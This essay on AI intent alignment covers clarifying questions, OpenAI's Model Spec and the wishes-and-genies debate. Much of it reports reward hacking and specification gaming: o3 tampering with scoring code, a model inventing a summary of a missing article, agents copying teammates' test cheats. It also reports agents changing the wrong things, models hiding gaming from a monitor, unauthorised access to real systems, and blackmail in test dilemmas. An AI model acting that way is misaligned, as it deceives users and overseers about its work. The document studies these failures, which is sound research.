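The alternatives have their own problems. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists objections to revealed preferences, including that people prefer some things that harm them and that they adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Informed preferences and interests avoid some of these objections, but they are further from anything the programmer has written, so the assistant has to infer more and can more easily make mistakes. Gabriel favours values as the target. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's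 definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and defines them as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely means to something else. One advantage is that a system can ask people about choices they have made and get an answer in words.

None of these targets settles whose intentions or interests count. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research has tended to consider a single human operator, and argues that people need to agree on principles collectively because otherwise some will impose their views on others. The dispute about refunds has lower stakes, and a manager can resolve it. The assistant can't resolve it by reading more carefully, but it can find out who has the authority to decide and tell that person the options.

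### When a question is worth asking

Even a text-only system can ask what an unclear instruction means, because the answer is text, and it may contain something that nobody had written down before. Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, note that people routinely repair misunderstandings by clarifying, correcting themselves and asking each other to elaborate. They argue that a fixed prompt is a poor substitute for context that the participants build together. If so, experiments that give a model one message and score its interpretation understate what an assistant could learn in a conversation.

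The effect of a question depends on what the principal already has in mind. If the assistant asks about the discount tests, the programmer reports an intention she already had, but if it asks about the overcharged customers, she forms one in response. If it asks her to choose between credit and refunds, she may reply that the decision isn't hers.

Questions also take up people's time. Suppose a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes of the programmer's time and a question takes 5. If the assistant is 80% confident that she wants a repair, guessing wastes 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average, so it should ask. At 98% confidence, guessing wastes only 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes on average, so it should go ahead. The break-even chance of a wrong guess is 5/60, so the assistant should ask whenever its confidence is below about 92%. The pragmatic listener discussed earlier could be 75% or 98% confident, depending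 on its prior, so whether the assistant should ask can depend entirely on what it knows about programmers in general.

The threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do. If deleting the wrong files would take 600 minutes to fix, guessing at 98% confidence loses 12 minutes on average, so the assistant should still ask.

This calculation assumes that the assistant's confidence is calibrated, so that it is right 98% of the time when it is 98% confident. If it is right only 85% of the time, each guess loses 9 minutes on average, but the assistant doesn't ask because it estimates the loss at 1.2 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the programmer's answer makes the intention clear. If only half of the answers do, and the assistant otherwise still has to guess at 80% confidence, asking takes 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 minutes on average, which is hardly better than guessing straight away.

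The assistant can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, counts this as a separate response from asking a question or showing no sign of having noticed that anything was missing. If the programmer needs one minute to read the assumption and can then stop a wrong attempt after 15 minutes instead of 60, she loses an average of 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4 minutes at 80% confidence, which is slightly better than asking. This works only if she reads the message in time and can undo whatever the assistant has done by then.

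### Agents that guess

Coding agents often guess when they should ask. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project or undoing a release. They based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour, and worded it in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target (one might say "the old one" when several things matched), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system. Each task had the same correct action in every wording.

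They tried five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agents acted, they changed something they shouldn't have, did more than the task required, or both. Unclear targets were the main reason for changes to the wrong thing. The agents were hardly less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would be serious, although the expected harm from a guess depends as much on how serious a mistake would be as on how likely it is.

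The agents ran in a mode that doesn't ask for confirmation before each action, which an agent might reasonably take as a sign that nobody is available to answer questions. Ji and colleagues have good reason to test this mode, since people increasingly use it. They cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. People who nearly always say yes may stop reading the question, so an assistant that asks too often can make its important questions less useful.

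Other experiments test whether models can tell when information is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from a standard set of software problems and found that models, now old, struggled to distinguish the incomplete descriptions from the complete ones. Training can improve this ability. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to judge the value of a question was right about whether to ask one 83.95% of the time, across vague and complete instructions. It asked on 85.6% of the vague instructions, but that figure is less informative because an agent that always asked would score 100%. Some other methods asked questions about as often but were much worse at judging when to ask.

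Some tests tell the agent to ask for clarification, which leaves less for it to notice on its own. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has agents question a simulated client before building a piece of software, and instructs them to clarify critical details such as the inputs and outputs. *ClarEval* (2026) tells coding agents to ask rather than guess when a request is ambiguous. Such tests can show how well an agent asks once it has been told to, but ordinary users seldom include such a reminder. SWE-Clar usefully scores what the agent learned about the requirements separately from whether the finished software works, since an agent could do well on one and badly on the other.

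### Which gaps a question can fill

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different kinds of missing information. They took 48 computer tasks and made six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The constraints are rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it may open. They tested five models in four *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools, with 20,160 runs in total.

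When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. In one task, the agent is asked for a line count in the full version and a suitable summary in the ambiguous version, and is given only the file's name in the version with no goal. Unclear context made the agents use about 66,600 more tokens per run, perhaps because they had to search for and compare possible data sources, but they didn't succeed more often. When the constraints were unclear, the agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

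The 73-point drop needs careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full set of rules, including rules the agent never saw, and deliberately provided tools that would break them. An agent can hardly obey a rule it hasn't been given. Still, the danger to the principal is real, because the work looks finished. If the programmer forgets to say that the assistant mustn't touch customer records, she may get a working program and not realise that the assistant has changed the records.

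Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. For example, if that combination succeeded in two of three fully specified runs, a run with a question counted as two-thirds of a success. This method is generous because it assumes that the reply supplies everything that was missing. Even so, they estimate that answers would mostly have helped agents complete unfinished work and would have prevented few of the broken constraints. That makes sense, because an agent with no hint of a rule has no reason to ask about it. The decision rule above has the same weakness, since an assistant can't weigh a possibility that hasn't occurred to it.

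How often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses (the software around the model) than between models. So when an assistant doesn't ask about a gap in its instructions, the harness may be the reason, and not asking is weak evidence that the model didn't notice the gap.

Experiments show that asking can help a great deal when the agent gets answers. In Ambig-SWE, models that interacted with a user about incomplete tasks improved their performance by up to 74% compared with working alone, though a typical gain may be smaller. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 incomplete software tasks in which the agent could question a simulated user once before starting. It estimated how much each category of information contributed to success and examined which questions users can answer. Extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because the replies fill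 the agent's context with irrelevant material.

In experiments with simulated users, the researchers start from a complete task and remove something, so the simulated user knows the full requirements and there is always a right answer. These experiments test whether an agent can recover a definite intent that the instruction failed to convey. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when the programmer still has to decide what she wants, or when finance and customer support give different answers.

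### OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly cover the situation. On this view, an instruction is only evidence of what someone values, though it is normally the clearest evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that conversations, memories and other context provide further evidence of what people intend.

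*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the change as asking the model to grasp what people actually want rather than follow instructions word for word. This summary makes the change sound more permissive than it is. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions from the same or a higher level of authority. The model should also keep what a user said separate from what it has concluded about her, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a standing preference. If the programmer asked last week for some tests to be deleted, that doesn't mean she wants the same today.

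*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people didn't fully anticipate, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI says the model may consider how a user would respond to information she lacks, and may raise the point with her, but shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". This seems right for the overcharged customers. Even if the assistant is almost certain that the programmer would want to refund them, it should tell her about the problem instead of sending the money.

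The Spec also says the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. Mowshowitz adds that the model should try to cover both readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and should check with people who might not endorse their request on reflection. This guidance is close to the calculation above but doesn't use numbers.

OpenAI handles conflicts between principals with a chain of command that ranks its own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this ranking by arguing that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions very broadly. The ranking can settle a conflict between a developer and a user, but not one between a company's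 finance and customer support teams if both are users of the same assistant, so somebody at that company has to decide.

OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. KIberblick describes what may be one such example, in which an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user before paying one with changed bank details. Hardly anyone would disagree, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, so the example gives the model little help with a request it is 90% sure it has understood.

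## Recognising an intention and acting on it

An assistant can work out exactly what the programmer wants and still do something else. Suppose it changes the expected values in her tests to whatever the broken program produces, then reports that all the tests pass. This is specification gaming whether or not the assistant understood her. It may have thought she only wanted the tests to pass, it may have known she wanted correct bills and ignored this, or it may have had good reason to be unsure.

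### From the CoastRunners boat to o3

In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The researchers expected a high-scoring system to finish the race as well. Instead, the boat went round in circles, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. Nothing in the system's training connected boats with races or races with finishing, so it had no concept of its designers' intention and could not have disregarded it.

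METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, contrasts this boat with modern language models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 many programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. In some runs, o3 got a high score by interfering with the scoring program or by finding the answer the program would check its work against. It did this in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on a second set, including every run of one task. On the second set, o3 could read all of the scoring code, which may have suggested the gaming and made it easier.

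After o3 had written one such plan, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. METR concludes that models like o3 understand what users want, and game the tasks because their goals differ from the users'. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said its actions did fit the user's intention. METR suggests that a model might treat some tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task already calls for hacking.

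METR then varied the instructions for one task, running each version 20 times and counting how often o3's first response contained a plan to game the score. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3's first response still contained such a plan in 14 of 20 runs. Misunderstanding explains this poorly, since the instructions ruled out the exploit quite directly. However, METR warns that the research scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably detect this, so it might act differently if the stakes seemed real.

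People who tried the same tasks earned more for higher scores, and METR knows of only one case in which a person gamed a task as the models did. But people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of people's honesty than it first appears, but it suggests that the instructions were clear enough for a human reader.

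### Gaming in eight settings

METR's examples come from coding and AI research, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one of them, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording a sale that doesn't count. In another, a model has to answer a batch of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model games the specification if it makes up an answer in the right format and doesn't mention that the description was missing. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

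Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, least often. These are all 2025 models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The settings differ in how clearly they show disregard. Nobody wants a summary of an article that doesn't exist, so it is hard to see the invented summary as an honest attempt to help. But in one multiple-choice setting, the model is told in the prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. A model that chooses this answer may be putting points above truth, or it may reasonably infer that whoever set up the grader wants it chosen. In the customer-service setting, the model should send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measure how much more often it leaves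 out the link for rude customers than for friendly ones. A model could do this to protect its rating, or because asking an angry person for a rating seems tactless.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that had gamed 10% of the time would game between 13.2% and 27% of the time after the training. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Coding tasks were a common part of the training, so models may have learned from them that unintended solutions are rewarded.

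Gaming increased as models improved, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from failing to understand instructions. Part of the increase reflects ability, though, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to reach the point where they could game them. More reasoning also did little to reduce gaming. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the high level, although in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models, however, gamed at least as much without reasoning as with it.

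Telling a model not to exploit a specific feature of its environment, or allowing it to give up on an impossible task, made gaming much rarer but didn't eliminate it. METR's instructions not to cheat were more general, and o3 may not have applied them to its exploit, although its answers about the user's intention make this less likely. A specific prohibition removes any doubt about what counts as cheating, so such doubt could explain the gaming it prevented but is a less likely explanation for the gaming that remained.

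### When other agents have already gamed the test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports more recent rates from experiments in which agents could see each other's work. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade the agents to change the tests or write code that treats the test inputs as special cases. If an agent couldn't complete the task as specified, it was to write "ABORT" and explain why. The principal's wishes were therefore unusually clear, and an agent that couldn't pass the tests honestly could say so.

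OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna broke the rule 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then told agents that the system would label a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. With this sentence added, 30 of 68 agents working alone broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team who didn't get the sentence and hadn't yet seen any teammates' work.

Seeing one teammate's cheat marked as accepted affected models differently. It raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a capable model could follow the instructions as written. Claude models may not be less prone to copying in general, though. Vaid notes that in another study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far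 more often than GPT-5.5.

The accepted cheat might be evidence of what the principal wants. A new employee who sees colleagues break a rule in the handbook and have their work approved may sensibly conclude that the boss no longer cares about the rule. Some agents reasoned this way in writing, citing the team's record as a sign that the approach was acceptable. Vaid also trained a probe on the activations of a small open model to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 1 corresponds to a prompt that explicitly allowed cheating, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak support.

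The inference is also bad in this case. The agents knew that "accepted" meant only that the code had passed the visible tests, so they learned nothing new from the label about what anybody wanted. And if they had copied the cheat because they thought it was allowed, they should have stopped once they learned that it wasn't. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the work and rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of agents still cheated after seeing one.

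Vaid's other explanation is that agents learn from the record how to pass the faulty test. This better explains why agents copied rejected cheats, but it can't explain why the label matters so much when the code is identical. Both probably contribute. A reminder of the rule also had less effect once the system had accepted a cheat. After a teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% if it was labelled "accepted".

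### Telling misunderstanding from disregard

Suppose the programmer finds that her assistant has changed the expected values in her tests. If it misunderstood her, telling it that she wants correct bills should solve the problem, and it would have had no reason to hide what it did. If it understood what she wanted and disregarded it, the reminder might change little, unless it also made the assistant expect her to check. An assistant with reasonable doubts would probably ask her, state its assumption, or opt out if that were easy, as with Vaid's "ABORT". Small cues about what she wants should also affect it strongly.

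By these standards, o3's behaviour on METR's modified task looks like disregard, because reminders had so little effect. The effect of specific prohibitions in the eight settings suggests that doubt caused some of the gaming there. Vaid's agents responded to cues, as they would if they were in doubt, but most of them cheated instead of using the way out, which doubt doesn't explain well.

A model may also lose track of a rule. METR had a task that allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned to do this to raise their score or had forgotten the instruction, and left the task out of its count. On another task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and tried to read them. METR counted these failed attempts as gaming.

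Motivated reasoning is harder to classify. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration mistake gave them internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model reasoning this way has evidence of what people want, but settles on whichever reading lets it carry on. It might well defend that reading if asked, so a better test would be to give the same evidence to another copy of the model that has no task to complete and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

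### Whether a later "no" shows earlier knowledge

METR asked o3 whether its plan fit the user's intention only after o3 had written the plan. The question itself might have prompted o3 to answer "no", since people rarely ask this unless they suspect that the plan doesn't fit. But o3 answered "yes" just as reliably on some other tasks, so the question didn't always prompt a "no".

A more serious problem is that judging a plan is a different task from making one. People often notice a mistake in an email only when they reread it after sending it, even though they already had all the information they needed to notice it. Similarly, o3's answers show that it could recognise the plan as unintended when asked, but not that it represented the plan as unintended while writing it. This distinction matters less to the programmer, because an assistant that can recognise the problem could at least check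 its own work. It matters more for deciding what to fix, because an assistant that never considers her intention needs a reason to consider it, while one that considers and overrides it needs different training.

Written reasoning is better evidence, because it comes before the action. OpenAI ran a classifier written by METR over 2,752 past queries to o3, and METR read the highest-scoring examples of o3's reasoning. These contained reasoning about gaming the task, much like o3's visible output. Still, a model can reason about how to get past a check without considering whether the user would mind. Vaid also cites research showing that written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour, and therefore treats the experiments with labels as stronger evidence.

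Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, looked at activations instead. They used 103 runs in which Qwen3.5-27B worked on programming problems with faulty tests, and it successfully gamed the tests in 42 of those runs. Another model labelled the passages in which Qwen reasoned towards gaming a test and those in which it declined to. The researchers calculated a direction that separates the average activations of the two groups, then used a tool to list the words that correspond most closely to each end. The words at the gaming end included "trick" and "disguised", while those at the other end included Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct".

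So Qwen's activations had something in common with the idea of a trick while it was reasoning towards the exploit. This is closer to evidence that a model knew what it was doing at the time than anything o3 said afterwards. But Qwen was often already writing about a workaround in those passages, so the words may just reflect what the text was about. Meek and colleagues also report that limiting activations along this direction made gaming significantly rarer with little loss of the model's abilities. Steering shows that the direction affects behaviour, but not that the model now attends to what the user wants. Kwon similarly found a gap between the intents that models represented and those they honoured.

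Activations may soon matter more than written reasoning as evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### The dispute over wishes and genies

People were arguing about the difference between knowing what someone wants and acting on it long before language models could do either. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a device called the Outcome Pump that brings about a specified outcome. Someone whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building sets the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The building explodes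 and throws her body into the air. The user could add a rule against explosions, but then the mother might fall from a window, and no short list of rules would capture everything that matters about a rescue.

A common objection to such stories was that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would surely understand that "make people happy" doesn't mean drugging them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered in 2013 that a machine could know exactly what its makers meant and not care. Its makers have to give it a goal before it is clever enough to help them choose one. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the machine may later understand their mistake perfectly but have no reason, under that goal, to correct it.

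In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. But he distinguished understanding what people value from *value identification*, which means having an explicit function that reliably separates good outcomes from bad ones and that people can consult. A machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett thought MIRI's researchers had expected value identification to be hard, since they put so much weight on the complexity of human values. In his view, GPT-4 came close to solving it, because anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get roughly the judgement of an ordinary person. GPT-4 also generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett didn't claim that this solved the separate problem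 of making a powerful system pursue those values.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that critics had misread the essay, whose central device isn't an AI and doesn't understand anything. The essay was about how much information must be built into a system's preferences before it will do what someone wants. If that took 13,333 yes-or-no answers, a superintelligent machine would know them all as facts about people, but they would affect its goals only if somebody built them in. By this standard, GPT-4's sensible answers about rescuing relatives show progress on beliefs, which Yudkowsky had always expected to be the easier part.

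Barnett's side replied that if a model can supply the 13,333 answers on request, then "do what this model judges to be good" is a short instruction that covers all of them. Bensinger objected that an instruction to phone a stranger and ask what is good is also short, and nobody thinks it solves much. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and knows little about its situation, whereas a language model's knowledge is already inside the system that developers are training.

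Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, thought Barnett had set too low a standard for the function. Knowing what to do when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is an ordinary human ability. The hard part, he thought, is finding a concept of "good" that remains good when a very powerful system pursues it as far as it can. Small errors in a model's picture of what people want might not matter in conversation, but could matter enormously when such a system acts on them. The panel of models that rated a failed trot fairly highly made a small mistake of this kind. Soares accepted that the best approach was probably to refer to people's judgement indirectly instead of writing out their values, but he thought most of the difficulty lay in getting a system to pursue any chosen goal at all.

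Bensinger argued that beliefs should be easier to learn than preferences because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about biochemistry will probably make mistakes elsewhere too, whereas one that doesn't care about people needn't be any worse at biochemistry. One critic replied that developers decide what training punishes, so they can punish bad behaviour as consistently as bad predictions. Bensinger answered that a system might behave well in training because this serves some other goal, and that rewarding good behaviour would reinforce that system just as much as one that really shared the developers' aims.

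The record of specification gaming supports Yudkowsky and Bensinger's distinction between recognising an intention and acting on it. o3 could describe a plan as going against the user's intention and still produce it. The record also shows that training can push a model away from what the user intended by rewarding the exploit. But Barnett was right that models do much of what people ask in the way they mean it. Even o3 gamed fewer than 1 in 100 runs on METR's larger set of tasks. GPT-4 had been through post-training, however, so its helpfulness doesn't show what a system would do after learning from text alone. Next-word prediction can teach a model that people get angry when someone deletes their tests, but under Yudkowsky's distinction this is a belief, which need not lead the model to leave the tests alone.

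The remaining dispute is mostly about more capable systems. Barnett asked Yudkowsky at what level of ability the trouble should begin, and suggested as a possible test a model that could do many remote jobs, pursue goals over months, accept being shut down, and generally carry out instructions as intended without blatant disobedience. Models have since become much more capable, but Anthropic's incidents show that they have sometimes misbehaved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, combines parts of both views. Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

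Another reply to Yudkowsky contains what may be the best case for optimism. A machine has to understand what people want before it can care about it, and MIRI's writers had worried that a machine able to understand this would already be dangerous. Language models acquired a good deal of this understanding while still fairly weak, so developers can use it in training. The reply includes the caveat that a model might meet the same training target by caring, by deceiving its developers, or in some other way.

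### Training models to act on what they understand

METR warns that punishing a model whenever a detector catches it gaming a task may teach it to game in ways the detector misses. This happened in an experiment Vaid cites, where models under strong pressure from a monitor kept gaming but wrote reasoning that hid it. METR would rather developers use a detector to find flaws in the scoring and then fix them, so that the exploit no longer earns any reward.

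In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to change how a model decides. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining such options in very similar situations reduced this only to 15%. Training it on the best version of another set of examples, in which the assistant also declined but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values, reduced it to about 3%.

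In a third set of examples, which were much less like the test, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test result as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model still chose the unethical option 19% of the time.

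The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test did little to improve behaviour outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios similar to the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

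Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved partly because it had learned from ordinary text to continue a dramatic scenario as science fiction often would, with an AI that turns on people. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained a base model on new stories in which AI systems behave well, then on ordinary example conversations. This reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger collection that also included documents about Claude's constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

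So text can affect whether a model acts well, not just what it knows about acting well. A model trained on the web learns both what people want from machines and how machines in stories ignore it. But researchers wrote and selected the experiment's documents for a purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that a web-trained model would develop good habits by itself. The dilemmas also test whether a model will do something plainly wrong to reach a goal, whereas the programmer's problem is whether it will choose her intention over a higher test score.

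More recent work leaves it unclear how far such training carries over. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude, working on its own, had found training methods that improved models' benchmark results for all 10 kinds of failure it worked on, without making the models less capable. But as Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed, a model can improve on a benchmark without improving much outside it. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, an assistant that has learned in training to leave the programmer's tests alone may still invent a figure when an invoice is missing.
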